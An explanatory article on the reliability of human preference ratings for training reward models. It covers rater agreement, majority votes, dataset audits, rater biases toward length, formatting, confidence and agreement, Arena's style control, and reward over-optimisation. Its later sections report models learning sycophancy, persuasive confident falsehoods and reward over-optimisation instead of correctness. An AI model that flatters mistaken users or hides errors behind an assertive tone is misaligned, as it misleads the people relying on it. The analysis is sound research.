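agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

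Agreement of 73% gives q = 0.84, so two raters who disagree on 27% of pairs could each be right 84% of the time. The equation also has a second solution, q = 0.16, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish raters who are right 84% of the time from raters who are wrong 84% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75% of the time.

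The calculation fails when raters share a bias. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the wrong answer is so persuasive that both raters always choose it, and that on the other pairs each is right 78.5% of the time, independently. They still agree on 73% of all pairs, but each is right on only 63%.

Many pairs also have no correct choice. *Diverging Preferences* examines why raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and allowed each dispute more than one cause. In MultiPref, raters' differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of disputes, and errors in the answers to only 14%. The HelpSteer2 figures were 44% and 24%. About a fifth of disputes in each dataset arose because the prompt was unclear and the two answers were based on different, reasonable readings of it. For example, one HelpSteer2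 prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command prompt. More careful rating would not remove this kind of disagreement, because preferring the first answer is not a mistake.

### What random errors do to a vote

Random error can be studied separately from both bias and taste. Suppose that careful raters would choose A over B with probability p, and that a slip reverses each choice with probability e, regardless of which answer the rater meant to choose. A recorded vote for A is then either an intended A that survived or an intended B that got reversed:

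observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Accidental votes for the wrong response shrink the majority's lead, but they can't reverse it while the error rate e is below one half. With e = 0.25, a 60% majority becomes 55%. The same formula covers voters who click at random, since a random click matches the intended choice half the time. If 10% of votes are random, e is 0.05.

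A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. For a fairly close contest with n votes, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n). The lead equals two standard errors when n is 1/(observed share − ½)², which is 100 votes for a 60% share and 400 for a 55% share. If raters make random errors at a rate of e, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 5% requires 23% more ratings, a rate of 25% requires four times as many, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

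Random error also shrinks the gap between scores. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 raters preferred A, reversing a quarter of the choices would lower A's expected share to 60% and the Bradley–Terry gap from 0.85 to 0.41. Training would still push towards A, but less strongly. With β at 0.1, the best possible model under the training objective would multiply the starting model's odds of giving A over B by about 58, instead of roughly 4,800.

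A developer could compensate with a lower β, though not perfectly, because random errors compress large gaps more than small ones. At the same error rate, a 99% majority becomes 74.5% and its score gap falls from 4.6 to 1.1, a loss of about three quarters, compared with half for the 70% majority. The reward model therefore learns too small a gap between terrible answers and slightly worse ones. Error rates that vary by subject cause a similar distortion. If raters make more errors on code than on recipes, the reward model will learn smaller gaps for code.

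All of this assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If a quarter of the raters who would otherwise choose A pick B because of its style, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, A's share falls from 60% to 45% and most raters choose B.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

Buyers can also collect several votes on each pair and keep the majority's choice. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed this idea in 1785, in what is now called his jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, then as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right when that probability is above one half and almost certain to be wrong when it is below.

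If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Their majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, about eight points more than a single rater. If 1,001 raters are each right 45% of the time, about 450 of them choose correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correct majority needs at least 501, which is more than three standard deviations above the average, so it occurs less than 0.1% of the time.

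*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides a small test of whether raters' errors are independent. Taking the majority vote of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Single contractors also agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was about 83% accurate if their errors were independent. A majority of three such contractors would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher who was also 83% accurate on 78% of pairs, very close to the measured 77%. The contractors' errors were therefore probably mostly independent, or the researchers shared any biases the contractors had in common.

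OpenAI nevertheless usually bought only one vote per comparison. With 30,000 votes, a developer can get three votes on each of 10,000 pairs or one vote on each of 30,000 pairs. Rating more pairs may be more useful, because a reward model can average out random errors across many similar pairs.

Keeping only the majority's choice also hides how divided the raters were. *Diverging Preferences* tested a reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels against one trained on every individual vote. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the majority-trained model still gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% chance of being preferred, compared with 58% for the other model. Neither model was good at telling disputed pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. A reward model trained to predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did better.

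### OpenAssistant's volunteers

When several raters rank three or more answers, the majority preferences can form a cycle. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. OpenAssistant had to handle this problem because several volunteers ranked the replies to each message. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, which accepts the most decisive majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

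The project's volunteers wrote most of its 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, and contributed 461,292 quality ratings. They earned leaderboard points for completing tasks, and extra points for writing replies that others ranked highly. A second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", listed the people who drew the most complaints and negative labels so that moderators could check them.

Many volunteers may not provide many independent opinions. A small group of heavy users contributed a large share of the data. In a survey of 270 people from the project's Discord server, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. If people in such a group prefer the same kinds of answers, adding more of their votes will not correct for that shared preference.

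Training on the volunteers' rankings gave mixed results. Kilcher and colleagues compared two models based on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, one with RLHF and one without. The RLHF model scored higher on a chat leaderboard (1,068 against 979) but lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). The researchers suspected this was because volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. Even accurate ratings are less useful if they cover different material from what the reward model will score.

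### Training on imperfect ratings

Removing doubtful ratings did not help in OpenAI's summarisation project. Contractors marked how confident they were in each choice. Low-confidence choices improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Dropping the contractors who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

When errors are random, a vote with error rate e in a close contest carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free vote. At an error rate of 40%, that is about 4%. Random votes, which are wrong half the time, mainly waste money. Votes with a higher error rate than that push training in the wrong direction.

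Errors in the ratings also make a reward model look worse than it is. If the recorded choices are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model will match only 84% of them. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose ratings they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the remaining group. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have.

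Perfect ratings would not guarantee a perfect reward model. Yan and colleagues trained a reward model on error-free comparisons in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. Its scores were still very inaccurate, partly because the comparisons covered only some of the possible pairs.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct either with an ordinary reward or with one that blended it with the lowest of a set of reward estimates, so that an answer earned less if any estimate was poor. After 800 training steps, accuracy on a set of school maths problems had fallen from 33.2% to 31.5% with the ordinary reward and risen to 36.4% with one version of the blended reward. The researchers did not vary the number of rating errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from raters, but it suggests that developers can partly protect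 a model from unreliable scores.

### The audit behind HH-Clean

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to find the bad ratings in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They scored every pair of answers with eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark, and counted how many models gave a higher score to the answer the crowdworker had chosen.

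All eight models agreed with the crowdworker on 37% of pairs, one to three did on 19%, and none did on 7%. The researchers conclude that more than a quarter of the data is of doubtful reliability. Three or fewer models agreed with the crowdworker on 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

One objection is that the yardstick consists of eight other reward models, and models that learned the same taste from preference data do not provide independent evidence. AI judges also agree more with some groups of people than with others. Jha tested three language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Yan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4. On 85 pairs chosen mainly because their two groups of raters disagreed, it matched the trained staff 64% of the time and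 the public recruits 44% of the time.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may depart from what people prefer. To check some of the results, three people judged 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, and explained their choices. They rejected a crowdworker's choice more often when more reward models had rejected it. Of the cases where they and all eight models rejected the crowdworker's choice, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mistakes. In one pair where all eight models rejected the crowdworker's choice, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker had preferred a reply that said to ask the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

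Another fault in many harmlessness pairs was that both answers were bad. A crowdworker who had to choose between two sets of instructions for cheating in an exam had no good basis for preferring one. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" option and removing the pairs they mark that way.

To make HH-Clean, the researchers reversed the 7% of labels that no reward model supported, removed the harmlessness pairs with low support, and kept the remaining disagreements, which they treated as genuine differences of opinion. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the original and the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two models on 100 prompts, and the one trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time.

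This does not settle the objection, because AI models both cleaned the data and judged the result. The researchers also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the data. Cleaning had removed or reversed many of the test labels that were hardest to predict, so accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the model had not improved.

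The decision to reverse labels has the best support, since people checked a sample of the reversed labels and found that most were real mistakes. Reversing also fits the theory better than OpenAI's filtering did, because a label that is wrong more than half the time becomes useful when reversed, while discarding one that is right more than half the time loses information.

### How few votes decide first place

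Some votes affect a fitted model much more than others. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each vote produces a gradient on the score gap equal in size to one minus the probability that the model gave to that result. If the model gives A a 0.95 probability of winning, a vote for A produces a gradient of size 0.05, and a vote for B produces one of size 0.95 in the opposite direction. In reward model training, one reversed label on a pair with an obvious winner can therefore cancel the effect of 19 correct ones.

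Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the votes with the most influence on Arena's ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

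This result is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect, and the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. When the researchers ran the same test on NBA games, which involve no raters, they needed to remove only 17 of 109,892 games to change the top team, so close rankings are fragile even when every result is recorded correctly.

MT-Bench was much more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions may be the reason, but it also ranks only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

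A stable ranking can also hide large differences between raters. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by the experts' verdicts and by the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. Switching rater groups moved the models' win rates by only about two percentage points, too little to reorder these six. Jha estimates that the same shifts would change the order of at least two models in 86% of ten-model rankings. A reward model learns from the individual verdicts, where the two groups chose opposite winners at least 9.2% of the time.

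## What raters favour besides correct answers

A more accurate response usually differs from the alternative in length, layout and tone as well, and a recorded vote doesn't show which of these differences decided the rater's choice. Surge AI blamed the bad votes in its audit on raters' preference for length, formatting and confidence. If raters do favour these qualities whatever the content, this is a systematic bias rather than random error.

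The cleanest way to test whether raters favour a property of responses, such as length, is to change only that property and see whether the ratings change. This requires new ratings, so researchers more often test whether the property predicts the winner in existing votes. That method shows only a correlation. For example, longer responses may win because they contain more of what the user asked for.

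Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used existing votes to compare Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. They had a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair of responses and mark which one showed more of a trait, such as verbosity. They then calculated

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which one response showed more of the trait, and agreement is the share of those in which raters chose that response. A strength of 0 means the trait does not help predict the votes, and a negative strength means raters tended to choose the response with less of it.

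Strength combines how much raters like a trait with how often the responses differ in it. The table shows the two separately, using figures calculated from the published results. The main number is how often raters chose the response with more of the trait, and the number in brackets is the share of comparisons in which the responses differed in it.

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
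| More verbose | 58% (96%) | 68% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| More concise | 40% (47%) | 28% (66%) | 36% (79%) |
| More structured formatting | 62% (71%) | 75% (47%) | 73% (20%) |
| More confident statements | 62% (43%) | 65% (22%) | 61% (44%) |
| Agrees more with the user | 66% (11%) | 52% (4%) | 56% (11%) |
| Agrees with the user even if wrong | 65% (5%) | 32% (2%) | 46% (5%) |
| Refuses to answer | 13% (7%) | 59% (5%) | 34% (16%) |
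| More factually correct | 68% (30%) | 76% (14%) | 76% (26%) |

The traits overlap, since a longer response has more room for lists and examples. Gemini can also be wrong, particularly about which response is more factually correct.

### Length

Raters in all three datasets usually chose the longer response, but Arena voters chose it much less consistently than MultiPref's raters. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their raters, so this doesn't prove that Arena voters are more tolerant of short answers.

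On the same MultiPref pairs, experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time, crowdworkers about 69%, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as an AI judge, about 70%. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would therefore only slightly reduce the preference for longer responses.

Length can also outweigh accuracy. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd raters, experts and language models a set of deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Collecting a separate rating for each quality, including accuracy, improved the language models' judgements but did not significantly improve the crowd's. The crowd raters probably missed many of the errors, since separate ratings should have helped if they had noticed the errors but cared more about length.

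### Formatting

When two responses differed in formatting, PRISM's raters chose the more structured one almost as often as MultiPref's raters did. PRISM still has the lowest score on the strength measure, at 0.09 against 0.17 for Arena and 0.23 for MultiPref, because its responses differed in formatting only a fifth of the time. It asked people to discuss values and controversial subjects, which models seldom answer with headings and tables. The training data for a reward model built on PRISM would therefore contain few examples of this preference.

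Findeis and colleagues mainly tested traits they had chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for traits automatically. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represented each difference using about four of 32 features. For each feature, they gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was prominent and had it describe how the responses differed. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

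The researchers applied this method to seven datasets, after removing mathematics, programming and other questions with objectively correct answers. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. The effect was larger in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. There, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

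Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to bullet points, and no other preference in the dataset varied as much from person to person. A reward model that gives each response a single score would still reward bullet points for everyone.

To check that the features were meaningful, the researchers compared them with explanations that some raters had written for their choices. An AI judge found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features are therefore related to the raters' stated reasons, though people often explain their own choices poorly.

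### Confident tone

A confident tone can make a false statement harder to notice, as well as attract votes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked several language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added an instruction that raters never saw. In different versions of the instruction, they told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the subject very well; to sound cautious and uncertain; to use simple language; or to use complex language.

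One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 responses, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. An instruction about tone might change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more when the response was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without any instruction about tone, partly because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought the cautious responses contained more errors. These results exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of responses to 24%.

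Careless rating is unlikely to be the main explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response from a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these misplaced responses as less factual, even though a response can be accurate without answering the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and then judge individual qualities to fit it.

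In the same experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error measured. Factual errors and changes to information given in the prompt lowered it much less.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. That alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence, since good responses may sound more assertive. The change in missed errors is stronger evidence, although it relies on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The models are also old, and newer ones make different mistakes, so the size of the effect may have changed.

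Later studies have found the preference for confidence in other data, though people seem to like confidence more in advice than in opinions on moral disputes. Movva and colleagues report that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's data. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. In votes from Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points.

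These later results show what raters choose, but do not test whether confidence makes errors harder to spot. One Arena result comes close to testing this. When one response claimed that it could generate images and the other said that it couldn't, the claim lowered the win rate by only 3 points, even though it was presumably false in a text chat.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because agreeing with a user is often correct, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. Counting every agreement as sycophancy would therefore exaggerate the problem. Sycophancy became widely known as a problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

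Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Arena, Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader labelled each claim with a category such as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

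The main measure is how often the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. On Arena, the chosen response was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, equally agreeable in 51.8% and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 points. The last two rows of the table give the same difference for responses that the grader flagged as wrongly agreeing with a claim or wrongly challenging one.

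| Gap between chosen and rejected responses, in points | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeability, all comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Agreeability, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Agreeability, contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Agreeability, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
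| Inappropriate challenge | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation of sycophancy, that raters generally prefer flattery, is too simple. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. Arena is the worrying case, because its voters favoured agreeable responses most strongly when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. But they slightly preferred less agreeable responses, by 3.5 points, when the user made an invalid claim of any kind but signalled openness to disagreement. Some voters may accept a correction if they were unsure to begin with.

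Arena voters also disliked false corrections more than they liked false agreement. When only one response wrongly agreed with the user, voters chose it about 55% of the time. When only one wrongly challenged the user, they chose the other about 74% of the time. Voters were right to penalise false corrections, but a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise all corrections.

Three AI graders all rated chosen responses as more agreeable on average in every dataset. They were less consistent about individual responses. Any two graders gave the same verdict on whether a response agreed inappropriately only 71–78% of the time, and the share each flagged ranged from 31% to 42%. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size. The comparison doesn't hold length or formatting constant, so some agreeable responses may have been chosen for other reasons. The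 researchers also didn't train a model on these ratings to see how much sycophancy resulted.

Findeis and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method. Arena voters chose the response that agreed with a mistaken user 65% of the time, while MultiPref's raters chose it 32% of the time. These cases made up 5% of the Arena comparisons and 2% of MultiPref's, so the percentages are based on a few hundred votes in each dataset. With both methods, though, Arena voters favoured responses that agreed with mistaken users, while recruited raters in at least one dataset did not.

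### Dislike of refusals

Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found on Arena, lowering a response's win rate by 31 points. Some refusals deserve to lose because the request was harmless, so the researchers read examples in which the feature was strong. They found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the other response often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. That effect remained when the researchers excluded every pair containing an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused can't fully explain it.

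In Anthropic's data, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Anthropic asked workers in its harmlessness task to identify the more harmful reply. Arena visitors get no such instruction, and someone who types a forbidden request usually wants it fulfilled.

PRISM's raters marked down refusals to express any view on a controversial subject by 14 points, and they also marked down definitive opinions. Neutral, formal language gained 9 points. Many developers combine public datasets, and one who combines PRISM, Arena and Anthropic's data trains a single reward model on conflicting preferences about the same behaviour.

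Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested whether it gave its highest score to the safe response out of several. It did so 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 25%. Random errors in the votes could not have produced a score so far below chance. When the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of question.

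### How Arena's style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control to try to remove some of these biases from its rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

Style control starts with four measurements of each pair: the difference in length, and the differences in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each difference is relative to the total:

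difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Responses of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly the same length, with a difference of −0.02. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens are also 20 apart, but their difference is −0.33. After putting the four differences on a common scale, LMSYS adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

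Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, the z values are the four style differences, and the c values are the weights that voters appear to give them. LMSYS fits the scores and weights together on all the votes, using the same style weights for every model. It then ranks the models by s alone, in effect estimating which model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting.

In LMSYS's analysis, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of the time. A response that used lists more by the same margin would win about 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111 because it then included some of the effect of length.

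These formatting weights look much smaller than the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found on the same site, also with length held constant, but the two figures measure different things. Movva and colleagues treated formatting as one feature and compared responses with more and less of it, on open-ended questions only. LMSYS split the effect between three overlapping counts and included all kinds of question. The evidence consistently shows that Arena voters like longer responses, but the estimated effect of formatting alone depends a good deal on the method.

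Style control changed the rankings of several models substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The leading version of ChatGPT stayed first.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) also tested the effects of emojis and emotional tone. An AI model sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which LMArena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Emojis had almost no effect after controlling for tone and formatting. Controlling for tone raised Claude 3.7's rank and lowered those of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Findeis and colleagues found that, in nearly every comparison,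 this Llama model was more verbose than the version Meta released publicly.

These adjustments don't correct for confident falsehoods. If voters believe a false answer because it sounds certain, the win still counts towards the model's score, because the formula doesn't measure certainty. Adding a measure of certainty wouldn't solve the problem. The formula has no information about which responses are true, so it would subtract the same average advantage from every confident response, including the correct ones.

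The correction also changes only the ranking, not Arena's published votes. A reward model trained on those votes in the usual way will still learn the preference for length.

### When style is part of the quality

Controlling for length can remove useful information. LMSYS gives the example of a model working through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its response both longer and more likely to be right. A regression on past votes can't fully separate these effects, so it attributes some of the benefit of better reasoning to length, and style control then removes that benefit from the model's score. LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this. These could compare versions of the same content rewritten at different lengths.

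Readers may also value the style itself. A list makes instructions easier to follow, and an example can clarify what a definition leaves unclear. In the Manning edition of the textbook, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys, and that a model that is more fun to use is valuable for that reason. That is a fair defence of rewarding style in a chatbot, as long as the style doesn't hide mistakes.

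Some apparent biases are reasonable judgements. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the raters were penalising irrelevance. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to mark down sustainability even when someone asks about it.

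Accuracy also matters to crowd raters. In all three datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined, raters chose the more factually correct response more often than the more verbose one, by 8 to 12 percentage points. However, Gemini labelled one response as more correct in only 14–30% of comparisons, while nearly every pair differed in verbosity. Length can therefore influence many more votes than accuracy does, even though raters care more about accuracy when they notice it.

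In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 Arena votes, allowing several reasons per vote. It listed clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and concision for 15%. Accuracy came up most often in questions about sports and history, and humour was more typical of the arts. The researchers then showed 50 people some of the response pairs with the winner marked and asked them to pick likely reasons from a list. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time.

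This makes the voters look more discerning than the discussion of length and bold text would suggest, and the 15% for concision shows that some preferred shorter answers. But GPT-4o and the 50 people had not spoken to the voters, so they were guessing at a sensible reason for a choice already made. They would probably credit a voter with valuing accuracy whether or not the voter had checked any facts.

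## Why training can learn persuasion faster than correctness

Training against a reward model makes a language model more likely to give the answer raters would probably choose. On an easy question, that is usually the right answer. On a hard one, the model may have no reliable way of finding the right answer, but it can make a wrong one more convincing by adding a statistic or removing a "perhaps". Raters miss more errors in assertive answers, so these changes can increase the reward.

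A small calculation shows why persuasion may come first. Suppose that a model gets a hard question right in 1% of its attempts and sounds authoritative in 30%, and that each of these adds the same amount, Δ, to the expected reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the initial push towards each one has a strength of

p(1 − p) × Δ

where p is how often the model already does it. Training works by comparing attempts that have a feature with attempts that lack it, so it learns slowly about anything rare. The push is 0.0099Δ towards being right and 0.21Δ towards sounding authoritative, which is about 21 times as strong. If the model never gets the question right, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. Tone also carries over between questions, whereas the answer to a question about tax law is no help with one about chemistry.

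### When the wrong answer wins the vote

The calculation assumed that raters reward truth and polish equally. Whether they do depends on how often they notice errors. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a polished wrong one. With probability d, the rater catches the error and votes for the right answer. Otherwise the rater goes by appearance and picks the polished wrong answer with probability s. Then

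P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − d) × s

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more polished wrong one. They notice the error with probability d, and then choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the polished answer with probability s. The correct answer gets most of the votes only if d is greater than 1 − 1/(2s). At s = 0.8, raters must catch more than 37.5% of errors. If they always choose the polished answer when they miss the error (s = 1), they must catch more than half. If polish makes no difference (s = 0.5), catching any errors at all is enough.

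If raters catch only 20% of errors, and those who miss an error prefer the wrong answer 80% of the time, the wrong answer wins 64% of votes. Adding more raters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong, by Condorcet's jury theorem, and training can then amplify the majority's mistake.

The value of d also depends on which errors a model makes, and training can change those. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which they catch 10% of the time. With s at 0.8, answers with obvious errors win 8% of votes and answers with subtle errors win 72%. Wrong answers win 40% of votes overall, so raters favour correct answers on average. But training makes obvious errors rarer. Once nine tenths of the wrong answers contain subtle errors, wrong answers win about 66% of votes, even though raters catch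 each kind of error as often as before.

This model overstates raters' accuracy by assuming that they never see an error where there is none. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overestimated how many errors cautious answers contained.

### Over-optimisation

Even if every rating were right, training could go wrong because a reward model only approximates the ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against the small models' scores and tracked how the large model scored it.

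They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the true score rose and later fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. The results fitted two formulas:

true score with best-of-n = x(a − bx)

true score with reinforcement learning = x(a − b log x)

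Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the damage that builds up later. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at x = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

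Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for the pattern. The first is that every score contains some error, so choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. Under their assumptions, this slows the gain but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the ratings, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

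Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the true score that the model reached at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

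Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the true score. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A newer result shows how little extra data can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified model of training:

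gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm limits the gain. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop training early, and training for longer requires vastly more comparisons. The gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about a fifth.

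The researchers tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to Arena prompts, and their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results. The formula also held when the ratings contained random errors. But the researchers again treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's judgments as the truth, so the simulated raters had no systematic bias.

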